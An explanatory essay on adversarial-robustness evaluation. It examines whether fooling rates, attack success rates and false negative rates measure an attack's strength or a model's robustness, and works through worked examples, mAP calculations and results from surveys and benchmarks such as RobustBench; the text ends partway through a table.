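# Whether fooling rate and false negative rate measure attack strength or model robustness

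## What the rates count and how they are calculated

An adversarial attack alters a machine-learning model's input so that the model fails on it. For example, adding faint noise to a photograph of a bus can make a model label it as something else, even though a person still sees a bus. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces such inputs back to work on spam filters in 2004, with a forerunner in 1988. Around 2013, researchers found that deep neural networks have the same weakness. The taxonomy separates evasion attacks, which alter the inputs of a trained model, from poisoning attacks, which tamper with its training. The rates discussed here come from evasion attacks.

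Papers on these attacks usually report how often the attack worked. For image classifiers, this number is called the fooling rate or attack success rate. For systems that have to find or catch something, it is often the false negative rate, the share of cases the system missed. Both rise when the attack succeeds more often. Some readers treat these rates as measures of the attack's strength, and others treat them as measures of the model's robustness. It is hard to tell who is right without knowing what goes into the numerator and denominator, which vary even between rates with the same name.

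### Models, attackers and threat models

A classifier takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. Its usual score is accuracy, the share of inputs that it labels correctly. An object detector takes a whole scene and returns a list of boxes. The number of boxes varies from scene to scene and can be zero. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes each box as having four numbers for position and size and a class label, often with a confidence score.

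An object detector can fail in ways that a classifier cannot. An attacker may try to make it miss objects, draw boxes around objects that are not there, or put the wrong label on a correctly placed box. Some attacks target speed instead of accuracy, making the detector produce so many candidate boxes that it becomes too slow to use.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be to cause any mistake or, in a targeted attack, one particular mistake. The main distinction in knowledge is between white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full access to the model, and black-box attacks, in which the attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs. An attacker without access can also use a transfer attack, which means building the adversarial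 example on a different model, the surrogate, and trying it on the model under attack, the victim.

An attacker's capabilities are mostly defined by how much it may change the input and how many times it may query the model. For images, the usual rule is that no pixel may change by more than a small amount. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) allows 4/255, which is four steps on the 0-to-255 scale of pixel brightness. Nguyen and colleagues cite two attacks on detectors that query the model between 50 and 100 times, and another that needs more than 600 queries.

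A success rate means very little without a threat model. An attacker with no limit on changes to the image could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog and count the classifier's new label as a success. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, concludes that success rates obtained under different threat models, or with different goals, are not directly comparable.

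### Two denominators for one name

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) did much to popularize the term fooling rate in *Universal adversarial perturbations*. They looked for a single noise pattern that would change the label a network gives to nearly any photograph. They computed the pattern from 10,000 training images, allowed it to shift each pixel value by at most 10, and added it to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The fooling rate was the share of these validation images for which the network's label changed. It was 93.7% for the network VGG-F and 77.8% for VGG-19.

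This calculation does not use the true label. If the network classifies an image of a bus as a lorry before the attack and as a tram afterwards, the image counts as fooled. It would also count if the noise changed the prediction from lorry to bus, the correct label.

The other denominator leaves out images that the model already got wrong before the attack. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, simulated an attack on models that recognise military vehicles in radar images, in which the attacker places small metal reflectors on and around the vehicle. Their fooling rate is the number of images that the model got right before the attack and wrong after it, divided by the number that it got right before. They credit the term to Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who use a different formula. The difference has little effect on their results, since the five models they attacked had test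 accuracies between 98.8% and 99.7%, which leaves very few wrong answers to exclude.

Recent work mostly uses the name "attack success rate", which is also ambiguous. Djilani and colleagues use it for the share of all inputs whose label changes. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) uses a hybrid, dividing the number of images that go from right to wrong by the total number of test images. Its experiments used 1,000 images that the defended models had classified correctly before the attack, so for those models the choice of denominator made no difference. Carlini and colleagues noted in a 2019 footnote that papers differ on whether the model must have classified the original input correctly.

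The choice of definition for an adversarial example matters more when a classifier is less accurate on unaltered inputs, because the definitions then count different cases. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, compare three definitions: the model changes its prediction, its new prediction is wrong for the original input, or its new prediction is wrong for the altered input. They consider the three nearly equivalent for accurate classifiers and small alterations. But the classifiers people most want to test are often defended ones, which may be less accurate. Vassilev and colleagues list lower accuracy among the drawbacks of adversarial training, the common defence in which a model trains on adversarial examples with their correct labels.

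The same attack on the same model and images can give different fooling rates, depending on how the rate is defined. If a classifier labels 80 of 100 images correctly before an attack and 60 after it, and the 20 it first got wrong stay wrong, the attack has turned 20 right answers into wrong ones. The fooling rate is 25% if it is calculated over the 80 images labelled correctly at first, and 20% if it is calculated over all 100, counting only changes from right to wrong. If every change of label counts, the rate over all 100 is between 20% and 40%, depending on how many of the 20 mislabelled images changed from one wrong label to another.

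From here on, fooling rate means the version over inputs that the model first got right, unless the text states otherwise.

### From fooling rate to performance under attack

Clean performance is a model's score on unattacked inputs, and performance under attack is its score on attacked inputs, using the same metric. For classifiers, performance under attack is also called robust accuracy. The fooling rate relates the two scores.

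Say a classifier gets C out of N inputs right, and an attack has fooling rate F. The attack spoils F × C of the right answers, and C × (1 − F) survive. If the inputs that were wrong at the start stay wrong, the survivors are all the right answers there are. Dividing by N gives

performance under attack = clean performance × (1 − fooling rate).

With the numbers from the example, 80% × (1 − 25%) = 60%. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues state the same identity.

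Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues meet the condition that inputs misclassified before the attack still count as wrong after it by attacking only the inputs that the classifier got right and scoring the rest as failures. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), a paper on running a standard attack with less computation, includes the same condition in its definition of robust accuracy, under which an image counts only if the classifier labels it correctly when clean and keeps that label under every alteration within the budget. This convention makes sense because an attacker can always choose to do nothing, which is enough when the model already gets the input wrong.

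The condition can fail when the attacker alters every input without checking the model's answers, as with a universal noise pattern or a transfer attack. Suppose the attack makes 25 of the 80 right answers wrong and happens to correct 5 of the 20 wrong ones. The classifier still gets 60 out of 100 right, but the fooling rate is now 25/80, or 31.25%, and the identity would give an accuracy of 55%. The general formula needs one more term, (1 − clean performance) × the share of wrong answers that the attack corrects. I expect this term to be small in most cases, but readers can't convert one number into the other exactly unless the paper reports it or rules it out.

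Where the identity holds, fooling rate and performance under attack must rank two classifiers with equal clean performance the same way, because each number is a rescaling of the other. When clean performance differs, the rankings can differ too. The classifier in the example goes from 80 right answers to 60, a fooling rate of 25%. A classifier that goes from 64 to 56 has half that fooling rate, 12.5%, but still gives fewer right answers under attack. Djilani and colleagues chose to report success rates with this in mind. They argue that robust accuracy reflects how good a model was to begin with as much as how well it resists attack. Success rates only partly solve this problem, since their formula also counts label changes among inputs the model already got wrong. They note that the success rate equals one minus robust accuracy only for a model with perfect clean accuracy.

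Neither rate, as reported in papers, covers every alteration the attacker could have made. Worst-case robustness is a model's performance under the most damaging attack that the threat model allows. Computing it would require checking every permitted alteration of each input, which is intractable in general, so experimenters run a particular attack and report its results. The robust accuracy measured this way is an upper bound on the worst-case figure. A stronger attack finds more failures, which brings the reported accuracy closer to that figure even though the model has not changed.

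### False negative rate

A false negative is a case that a system should have caught but missed. The false negative rate is the number of false negatives divided by the number of cases the system should have caught. It has two main uses in this literature.

For object detectors, the false negative rate is calculated over the objects in the picture. Nguyen and colleagues define it as false negatives divided by the sum of false negatives and true positives, where true positives are objects the detector found. A rise under attack suggests that objects vanished or were given the wrong label. In *REAP*, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) used the rate for road signs. They rendered adversarial stickers onto 14,651 signs in real street photographs, matching the angle and lighting, and ran three detectors on the results. The attacks failed on most images, although such attacks succeed nearly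 every time on simpler benchmarks.

For a filter, the false negative rate is the share of hostile inputs that get through, such as malicious files that pass a malware scanner or harmful requests that pass a filter in front of a language model. Carlini and colleagues use malware as an example of a case where a defender may care about only one kind of error. A malicious program that passes as benign is a breach, while a harmless program that the scanner blocks may not interest someone studying attacks. A language model may still refuse a harmful request that gets past the filter, so the filter's false negative rate can be higher than the attack success rate against the whole system.

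The false negative rate has a close relative in recall, the share of cases to catch that the system did catch. Every such case ends up either caught or missed, so

false negative rate = 1 − recall.

The false negative rate is one minus recall, an ordinary measure of how well a detector does its task. On attacked images, it therefore measures performance under attack, with a higher rate meaning worse performance. Nguyen and colleagues nonetheless classify the false negative rate as a measure of attack strength and task performance under attack as a measure of model robustness.

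The false negative rate also differs from the fooling rate, even for a filter. Suppose a scanner catches 90 of 100 malicious files, but only 45 after the attacker disguises all of them. Its false negative rate rises from 10% to 55%. If the ten files it first missed stay uncaught, the fooling rate over the 90 it first caught is 45/90, or 50%. The 55% is higher because it includes the ten files that needed no disguise. Recall then follows the same identity as accuracy: 90% × (1 − 50%) = 45%. To isolate the effect of the disguise, a reader needs the false negative rate from before the attack as well as the rate under attack.

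For a detector, the rate also depends on the chosen confidence threshold, which is the minimum confidence at which a box counts. A higher threshold means more missed objects, even without an attack.

### Mean average precision

Mean average precision (mAP) is the standard score for object detectors, and higher is better. It was designed so that evaluators don't have to choose a single cut-off.

Calculating mean average precision (mAP) starts with deciding which predicted boxes are hits. A box is a hit if it has the right class and overlaps a real object's box enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and the usual threshold is 0.5. If several boxes fit the same object, only one is a hit and the rest are false detections. The boxes of each class are then sorted by confidence, and precision and recall are calculated at each step down the list. Precision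 is the share of boxes so far that are hits, and recall is the share of all real objects found so far. The area under the curve of precision against recall is the average precision for that class. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018) explains that mAP is the mean of this value over all classes. Many papers also average over ten overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, and Nguyen and colleagues use the name mAP for an average over thresholds, so two mAP figures are not always the same quantity.

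In a simple example, a test set contains four cars and a detector returns five boxes. From most to least confident, the boxes are a hit, a hit, a false detection, a hit and a false detection. Precision after each box is 1, 1, 2/3, 3/4 and 3/5. Recall rises to 1/4, 1/2 and then 3/4, where it stops because the detector never finds the fourth car. The usual procedure, described in *A Survey of Self-Supervised and Few-Shot Object Detection* (2021), smooths the precision-recall curve before measuring the area under it. Each level of recall is given the highest precision available at that level or any higher one. The first two cars then contribute 1/4 × 1 each, the third contributes 1/4 × 3/4, and the fourth contributes nothing, so the average precision is 0.69.

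Now let an attacker interfere in three different ways.

| What the attack does | Boxes from most to least confident | False negative rate | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean images) | hit, hit, false, hit, false | 25% | 0.69 |
| Moves a false box to the top of the list | false, hit, hit, hit, false | 25% | 0.56 |
| Suppresses the least confident hit | hit, hit, false, false | 50% | 0.50 |
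| Suppresses the most confident hit | hit, false, hit, false | 50% | 0.42 |

When a false box moves to the top of the list, the average precision falls from 0.69 to 0.56, although the detector still finds every car it found before. Suppressing one hit makes the detector miss one more car, but the average precision falls to 0.50 or 0.42 depending on which hit it is. If the attack adds a hundred false boxes below every hit, the average precision does not change.

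This is why mAP has no counterpart to the identity for classifiers. Accuracy is a count of right answers, and each input that the attack spoils lowers it by the same amount. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020), which presents a toolbox for diagnosing why a detector loses points, lists three ways a detector can lose mAP: false detections, missed objects, and confidence scores that rank false detections above hits. A fooling rate or false negative rate reflects at most part of this loss. An attack can also shift a box just enough that its overlap falls below the threshold, which turns one hit into both a missed object and a false detection.

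The units also differ. For detectors, researchers often compute the fooling rate per image, so they must decide what counts as a fooled image. Nguyen and colleagues cite an attack whose developers counted a success only when every box in the image disappeared. Under that rule, an attack that hides nine of the ten pedestrians in a street scene from the detector fails, even though the false negative rate is at least 90%. The mAP can't be calculated from such a count, so measuring a detector's performance under attack requires running it on the attacked images and computing the mAP again.

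### One number, two ingredients

Each of these rates comes from running a particular attack against a particular model, and changing either one can change the rate substantially. Lemeire and colleagues' reflectors had a fooling rate of 69.1% against one radar model when an optimiser chose their positions and angles, and 7.4% against the same model when the arrangement was largely random. Djilani and colleagues kept the attack the same and changed the model. The success rate of LGV, a transfer attack, fell from 87.39% to 2.17% when they used it against a model with a defence from 2020.

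Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed one noise pattern for each of six networks and tried every pattern on every network. The pattern made for VGG-19 changed 77.8% of VGG-19's labels and 53.6% of GoogLeNet's. The pattern made for GoogLeNet changed 78.9% of GoogLeNet's labels but only 39.8% of VGG-19's. The fooling rate therefore depends on both the pattern and the network, so the 53.6% can't be attributed to either one alone.

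## The view that the rates describe the attack

Nguyen and colleagues' survey of attacks on object detectors classifies the fooling rate, which it calls the fooling ratio, and the false negative rate as measures of attack strength. Attack strength is one of the survey's six categories of evaluation measures. The others are time cost, number of queries, perturbation distortion (how much the attack changes the image), transferability and model robustness.

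| Heading | Measure | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Attack strength | False positive rate | False detections divided by false detections plus true negatives |
| Attack strength | False negative rate | Missed objects divided by all objects |
| Attack strength | Fall in mAP | Drop from the score on clean images |
| Attack strength | Fooling ratio | Share of images attacked successfully |
| Attack strength | Image-level blind degree | Share of images in which the detector still finds at least one object above a set confidence |
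| Attack strength | Instance-level blind degree | Average number of objects per image that the detector still finds above a set confidence |
| Model robustness | Performance under attack | Score on attacked images |
| Model robustness | Effective robustness | Performance under attack minus what clean performance would predict |
| Model robustness | Relative robustness | Performance under attack of one model minus that of another |

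This scheme divides measures of attack strength into two groups. The false positive rate, the false negative rate and mAP measure "base model task performance". The fooling ratio, the blind degrees and changes in the first group's scores measure "attack effectiveness". So a rise in the false negative rate indicates a successful attack, while the rate on its own measures the detector's performance. Despite their name, the blind degrees are lower for a blinder detector, and a detector that finds nothing scores zero on both.

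The distinction between attack strength and model robustness is slight for mAP. The fall in mAP counts as attack strength and mAP on attacked images counts as model robustness, but anyone who knows the mAP on clean images can calculate one from the other.

Nguyen and colleagues classify these measures as belonging to the attack but don't explain why. They give a reason only for leaving the fooling rate out of their own experiments, which is that each paper defines a successful attack to suit its own set-up and aims. This is a reason not to compare fooling rates across papers, but it doesn't show that the fooling rate measures attack strength. It even counts against that view, because a measure of strength should allow comparisons between attacks.

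Other researchers classify the measures similarly. In *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) list attack success rate as a measure of attack effectiveness. Their measures of model robustness are the average distance from test inputs to the nearest decision boundary (where the model switches from one label to another), the size of the perturbation, and the number of independent directions in which adversarial examples lie. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), another survey, lists both attack success rate and fall in mAP as measures of an attack's efficacy. Lemeire and colleagues use the fooling rate, averaged over vehicle classes, as their main measure of how well their reflectors work.

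### The case for the view

A better argument than the survey's starts from the fact that the people who build an attack usually decide what counts as success. *DisPatch* (2025) presents a defence against adversarial patches (printed or digital stickers) and tests it on 873 photographs from the APRICOT benchmark. The attacks try to make a detector report objects that don't exist. An attack succeeds if the detector draws at least one wrong box with confidence above 0.3 and an overlap of 0.1 with the patch. Under the rule mentioned earlier, which requires every box in the image to disappear, a photograph with one extra low-confidence box would be a failure. The two rules suit attacks with different goals, but both produce a number called the success rate.

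Switching to mAP removes the need for such a rule, but *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) argues that mAP overstates what patch attacks do to self-driving cars, because a lost or added box lowers the score even when it doesn't affect safety. It also objects that the usual success rate counts some cases that are not real successes. The paper lists eight earlier patch attacks, all evaluated with mAP and three also with success rates.

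Another argument for this view is that the rates depend on the attacker's budget. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, point out that success rate is highly sensitive to the permitted size of the perturbation, so an attack may do well at one size and badly at another. They add that attacks use very different amounts of computation. Some restart many times or search for good settings, which gives them an advantage in any comparison that doesn't limit computation. If a rate can rise because the attacker was allowed more computation or a larger perturbation, with no change to the model, it is natural to read the rate as describing the attack.

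The success rate sometimes changes little when the pixel limit rises. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) tested attacks on medical-imaging classifiers with pixel limits from 2/255 to 32/255. In its black-box tests on convolutional networks, this sixteenfold increase raised the success rate only from 75.5% to 79.0%. The rate in those tests was a poor guide to how much the attacker had altered the image, and two attacks with the same rate could differ widely in visible damage.

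Another argument is that a very strong attack can push the rate so close to 100% that it no longer separates models. Hingun and colleagues pasted synthetic road signs onto random backgrounds and put two 10-by-20-inch patches on each sign. The success rate was between 96.4% and 100% on five of six detectors. It was 99.6% on the Faster R-CNN detector and 98.8% on the same design after adversarial training, so the defence seemed to do almost nothing. With a single 10-by-10-inch patch on signs in real photographs, the rates for these two detectors were 39.2% and 5.1%.

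But a ceiling also hides differences between attacks, because no attack can score higher than one that succeeds on every image. Saturation is therefore a reason to test with weaker attacks as well, and doesn't favour either reading of the rate.

### Eight attacks on one detector

The view is strongest when the model stays the same and only the attack changes. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026) compares patches for radar images in this way. On one detector, its own patch produced a false negative rate of 41.3%, against 30.4% for AdvPatch, the second best. Since every patch was tested on the same detector, the difference comes from the patches.

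Nguyen and colleagues ran a larger comparison of this kind, measuring falls in mAP instead of rates. They attacked a Faster R-CNN detector on images from COCO 2017, a standard collection of photographs of everyday scenes. Each attack could query a model once or ten times. Most could change each pixel by at most 10/255.

The table gives the falls as percentages of the clean score. I recalculated them from the mAP columns, which imply a clean mAP of 58.1.

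| Attack | Fall in mAP, one query | mAP after ten queries | Fall in mAP, ten queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPatch | 4.8% | 54.4 | 6.4% |
| CAT, two surrogates | 6.4% | 48.4 | 16.7% |
| DPAttack | 19.4% | 46.5 | 20.0% |
| EBAD, one surrogate | 24.3% | 45.1 | 22.4% |
| EBAD, two surrogates | 23.6% | 45.0 | 22.5% |
| TOG, adding false objects | 11.5% | 45.0 | 22.5% |
| TOG, hiding objects | 22.9% | 40.2 | 30.8% |
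| TOG, untargeted | 16.9% | 25.8 | 55.6% |

Three of the percentages that Nguyen and colleagues print for ten queries don't match their own mAP columns. For the version of TOG that adds false objects, they print 14.77%, but the columns give 22.55%. Mistakenly using the clean score of another detector, YOLOv3, would give the printed figure. On YOLOv3, they print 60.22% for untargeted TOG and 22.68% for DPAttack, but the columns give 58.90% and 14.77%. The DPAttack error changes the order of the attacks on YOLOv3. DPAttack ranks ahead of both versions of EBAD by the printed figure, but behind them and CAT by the recalculated one.

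Even with the detector fixed, the table's ranking of attacks depends on conditions such as the number of queries. Untargeted TOG comes fifth with one query and first with ten. EBAD does slightly worse with ten queries than with one. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this may be because its optimisation method comes from attacks on classifiers and doesn't target mAP directly.

DPatch shows how much test conditions can affect a result. It caused a fall of only 6.4%, but its developers designed it for far longer runs. Nguyen and colleagues say in one passage that it needs 1,000 to 20,000 queries, and in another they mention up to 200,000 iterations in the original code. Its success also depends on the patch's position in the image. Nguyen and colleagues did give DPatch and DPAttack an advantage by exempting them from the pixel limit, under which they would have been useless.

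The choice of software may also affect the results. Nguyen and colleagues took DPatch from a public library, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, and rewrote TOG for a different programming framework. Cinà and colleagues found that another attack, APGD, scored 90.9% on their measure of attack quality in one library and 26% in the toolbox. They trace such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss function. The 6.4% is a result for one implementation with ten queries and should not be read as DPatch's general strength, though none of this shows that the toolbox's DPatch is faulty.

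Optimality, the measure that Cinà and colleagues use, is a better candidate for measuring attack strength than a raw success rate. They run many attacks on the same model and, for each attack, plot the model's accuracy against the size of the perturbation. They also draw a curve through the lowest accuracy that any attack reached at each size. An attack's score depends on the area between its curve and this lowest curve, scaled so that an attack that matches the lowest curve at every size scores 1. Its overall score is the average across models. They tested 102 attacks on nine networks, with the same query limit for each attack.

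This method compares each attack with what other attacks achieved against the same model, so a fragile model does little to raise an attack's score. A fooling rate does not include this comparison. Optimality still depends on which attacks are in the collection, since adding a stronger one can lower the scores of all the others.

### What a count of successes leaves out

Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020) argued in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* that the fooling rate gives too little information even about attacks. Researchers at the time used it to measure both how effective attacks were and how susceptible models were, and Mopuri and colleagues thought it measured each only partially. The version they used counts any change of label. If one attack makes a network label a mixing bowl as eggnog and another makes it label the bowl as a viaduct, each counts as one success, although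 the first mistake is smaller because photographs of eggnog usually contain a bowl.

They therefore proposed the fooling rate at rank K, the share of images whose original label drops out of the network's top K predictions. With K = 1, this is the ordinary fooling rate. With a larger K, the attack must push the original label further down the ranking.

Mopuri and colleagues tested seven attacks on four networks, using 10,000 ImageNet photographs that the networks had labelled correctly. DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that moves an image across a decision boundary, had a very high ordinary fooling rate. But it almost always swapped the network's top two labels, and it never pushed the original label below third place. The area under its curve of fooling rate against K was 0.02 on every network. Projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps that increase the model's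 error, had areas between 0.68 and 0.83.

They also measured how much the old and new labels differed in meaning, using a database of word relations, and in appearance, using the network's own weights. Universal noise patterns caused larger errors of meaning than attacks tailored to each image. Some simple attacks with lower fooling rates caused larger errors of this kind than attacks with higher rates.

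DeepFool scores low partly because it stops as soon as the label changes, which is enough for an attacker who wants any mistake at all. Mopuri and colleagues also didn't hold DeepFool to the pixel limit they set for most of the other attacks. Still, their results show that attacks with similar fooling rates can affect a model very differently, so the rate is at best a narrow measure of attack strength.

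The new measures also leave open whether the rate describes the attack or the model. Mopuri and colleagues suggest that a robust model should have a small area under the curve for several attacks, which makes the area a measure of the model too. Under a simple one-step attack, the area was 0.70 for CaffeNet and 0.19 for ResNet-152. Under DeepFool, it was 0.02 for all four networks.

### When the model changes

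The view is harder to defend for the false negative rate than for the fooling rate. The false negative rate is one minus recall, so it can be above zero even on ordinary photographs, whereas a measure of attack strength should be zero when there is no attack.

Hingun and colleagues provide the figures to check this. For each type of road sign, they used five photographs to design one patch, then applied it to signs in other photographs. They attacked three detectors and adversarially trained versions of each. The false negative rates were as follows.

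| Detector | No patch | Small patch | Medium patch | Large patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 4.3% | 15.4% | 22.4% | 50.0% |
| Faster R-CNN, adversarially trained | 3.1% | 3.8% | 6.1% | 13.9% |
| YOLOF | 18.5% | 33.7% | 42.7% | 72.8% |
| YOLOF, adversarially trained | 21.0% | 22.5% | 27.1% | 57.7% |
| DINO | 14.1% | 32.0% | 35.4% | 62.8% |
| DINO, adversarially trained | 9.4% | 1.8% | 1.2% | 3.6% |

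YOLOF misses more signs with no patch (18.5%) than Faster R-CNN misses with a small one (15.4%). Measuring the rise in the rate, as Nguyen and colleagues do, accounts for the signs a detector misses without a patch, but the rise still depends on the detector. The small patch adds about 11 percentage points for Faster R-CNN and less than one for its adversarially trained version, though the size of the patch and the method of making it are the same. For the adversarially trained DINO, the patch lowers the rate from 9.4% to 1.8%. Hingun and colleagues suspect that this detector had overfitted to the kind of patch it saw in training.

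Differences along a row of the table describe the attack, because only the patch size changes. Down a column, the detector changes while the patch size stays the same. Hingun and colleagues use their numbers to describe both attacks and defenses. They define the success rate as a measure of how effective an attack is, and conclude that patch attacks are less effective than people had believed. But they also state that lower false negative and success rates are better for defenders, and use them to judge how well adversarial training works.

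The success rate also depends on the photographs. In a version of the benchmark that groups the signs into 11 classes, the small patch succeeded against Faster R-CNN 73.1% of the time on synthetic signs and 39.2% of the time on real ones. Lighting accounted for much of the difference. When Hingun and colleagues stopped matching the patch's brightness and contrast to the scene, the success rate rose by 23 percentage points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN.

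Others also switch between the two readings. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues exclude initially misclassified inputs from the success rate to isolate the attack's effectiveness, but then describe the result as showing how vulnerable the model is. Nguyen and colleagues classify the fall in mAP as a measure of attack strength, but rely on it when they call the detectors DeTR and GLIP relatively robust. They also list success rate and false negative rate as Hingun and colleagues' metrics in a table of earlier robustness evaluations.

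A defender of the view could answer that these conclusions about models were premature. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) presents an attack that lowered DeTR's mAP by 97.7%, from 42.1 to 0.97. Nguyen and colleagues had measured a fall of about 8% with a different attack and different settings. On this account, DeTR looked robust because the earlier attack was weak against it.

That answer is persuasive about DeTR, but it undermines the survey's classification of metrics. *Corrupting Attention* treats a lower mAP on attacked images as the sign of a stronger attack, while Nguyen and colleagues list that score under model robustness. If a metric describes the attack whenever a stronger attack can change it, then performance under attack must be classified with the rates as a description of the attack.

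Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, accept something close to this conclusion. They argue that measures that depend on an attack can't reveal a model's intrinsic properties, and they include results from AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for testing classifiers. Their alternative is to calculate how sensitive the model's output is to small changes in its input. For an input x and a small change δ, the shift in the predicted probabilities is approximately

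½ δᵀF(x)δ,

where F(x) is the Fisher information matrix, calculated from the slopes of the model's log-probabilities with respect to the input. The shift here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The largest eigenvalue of F(x) shows how much damage the worst small change of a given length can do, and its average over a test set gives a score for the model, with lower being better.

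The score is calculated without an attack, so it better fits the idea of a model's own robustness. But the formula is an approximation for small changes, and a large patch on a road sign is not a small change. Zhang, Li and colleagues also support the score by showing that it correlates with attack results, and they present it as a complement to attack-based tests. The correlation is evidence for the score only if attack results contain some information about the model.

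Hingun and colleagues tested whether a weak attack had made their defended detectors look more robust than they were. They attacked the detectors again with a separate patch for each individual sign, which gives the attacker much more freedom. The attack's success rate rose from 5.1% to 16.0% on the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN and from 0.1% to 2.7% on the adversarially trained DINO. Patches made on other detectors mostly did worse than the original ones, and adding random noise or colour changes while making the patches had little effect. Hingun and colleagues tentatively concluded that the adversarially trained detectors are robust on this task, but they wanted more research before fully trusting the result.

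## The view that the rates describe the model when the attack is fixed and strong

Many researchers report fooling rates to compare models rather than attacks. They hold the attack, the threat model and the test images constant, change only the model, and take a lower rate to mean a more robust model. A crash test works the same way. Damage depends on the speed of impact as well as on the car, but if every car hits the same wall at the same speed, differences in damage come from the cars.

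The attack also has to be strong, because a weak attack can fail on a fragile model. For this reason, Hingun and colleagues attacked their defended detectors a second time with patches made for each sign.

### Eighteen ImageNet models

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, compared 18 networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet (2012) to NASNet (2017). They state that a higher attack success rate suggests a less robust model. They tested each model on images from a common set of 1,000, leaving out those it misclassified. This gave each model a slightly different set, so they repeated the comparison on the 327 images that all 18 models classified correctly and found consistent results.

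But the success rates differed little between the models. A one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, succeeded less than 3% of the time when it had to produce a particular wrong label. Stronger, multi-step attacks succeeded nearly every time on almost all of the models.

One setting of the Carlini–Wagner attack gave intermediate success rates, but they were misleading. The attack's confidence parameter sets how far the wrong label's raw score must exceed all the others before the attack counts as a success. With the parameter at 40, the success rate against a small network, MobileNet-0.50-160, was close to zero, although other measures showed it to be one of the most vulnerable of the 18. Su and colleagues explain that raw scores span a different range in each network, so even with the attack and its setting fixed, a gap of 40 is harder to reach on some networks for reasons unrelated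 to robustness.

Su and colleagues therefore based their main comparison on the smallest alteration that fooled each model. For six networks with the best combinations of accuracy and robustness, they fitted the line

largest pixel change = 0.062 + 0.029 × ln(classification error).

AlexNet mislabels 43.1% of unaltered images and NASNet 17.3%, so the line gives about 0.038 for AlexNet and 0.011 for NASNet. NASNet, the more accurate network, needs less than a third of the alteration that AlexNet needs. A success rate near 100% on both would not show this difference.

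### Worst-case robustness and the upper bound

The formal case for this view starts from worst-case robustness. Let R(f, a) be the accuracy of model f under attack a, where an attack is any procedure that picks a permitted alteration, or none, for each input. The worst-case accuracy W(f) is the minimum over all such attacks:

W(f) = minₐ R(f, a).

This is why the accuracy measured under any one attack is only an upper bound on W(f). The gap between the two is the attack's shortfall, s(f, a), which is the share of inputs that some permitted alteration would spoil but this attack did not:

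R(f, a) = W(f) + s(f, a), with s(f, a) ≥ 0.

For two models f and g under the same attack, the measured difference is

R(f, a) − R(g, a) = [W(f) − W(g)] + [s(f, a) − s(g, a)].

The first bracket is the difference researchers want to know. The second is an error, and fixing the attack does not remove it, because the shortfall also depends on the model. A strong attack limits the error. If both shortfalls are at most 2 percentage points, they differ by at most 2 points, so a measured lead of 3 points must reflect a real difference between the models.

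W(f) also applies to only one threat model, and a model that ranks first when the attacker may make only small changes can rank lower when larger changes are allowed. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) studies how comparisons between models change as the allowed size of the changes increases.

The documentation for *RobustBench*, a public benchmark by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, gives a small example of the upper bound. It attacks a defended network on 50 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a pixel limit of 8/255. The network labels 46 of the unaltered images correctly. Under ordinary projected gradient descent, its accuracy is 58%, or 29 images. APGD-CE, a version that adjusts its own step size, makes the network mislabel 19 of the 46, leaving 27 correct, or 54%. APGD-DLR, which uses a different loss function,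 then makes it mislabel one of those 27, leaving 52%. The network was the same throughout, so the fall from 58% to 52% comes entirely from the attacks.

The same network has a robust accuracy of 59.53% on the benchmark's leaderboard, which uses stronger attacks. This doesn't contradict the bound, which holds only for a fixed set of images. With 50 images, the standard error is about 7 percentage points.

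### RobustBench and AutoAttack

RobustBench ranks defended image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a package of four attacks. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it, so the package is at least as strong as its strongest member. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the four as two versions of APGD, an attack called FAB, and Square Attack. Square Attack is black-box, so it can still work when a model's gradients are useless to the others. The settings are the same for every model, so researchers can't choose weak ones for their own defence.

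AutoAttack remains the benchmark's standard tool, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (2026) took 98 defended CIFAR-10 models, all published between 2018 and 2024, from the leaderboard for the 8/255 limit. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) listed a network from 2024 as still in first place.

The table shows six of the 76 entries in the version of this ranking that Croce and colleagues publish with their software. The fooling rates in the last column are calculated from the two accuracies.

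| Rank | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
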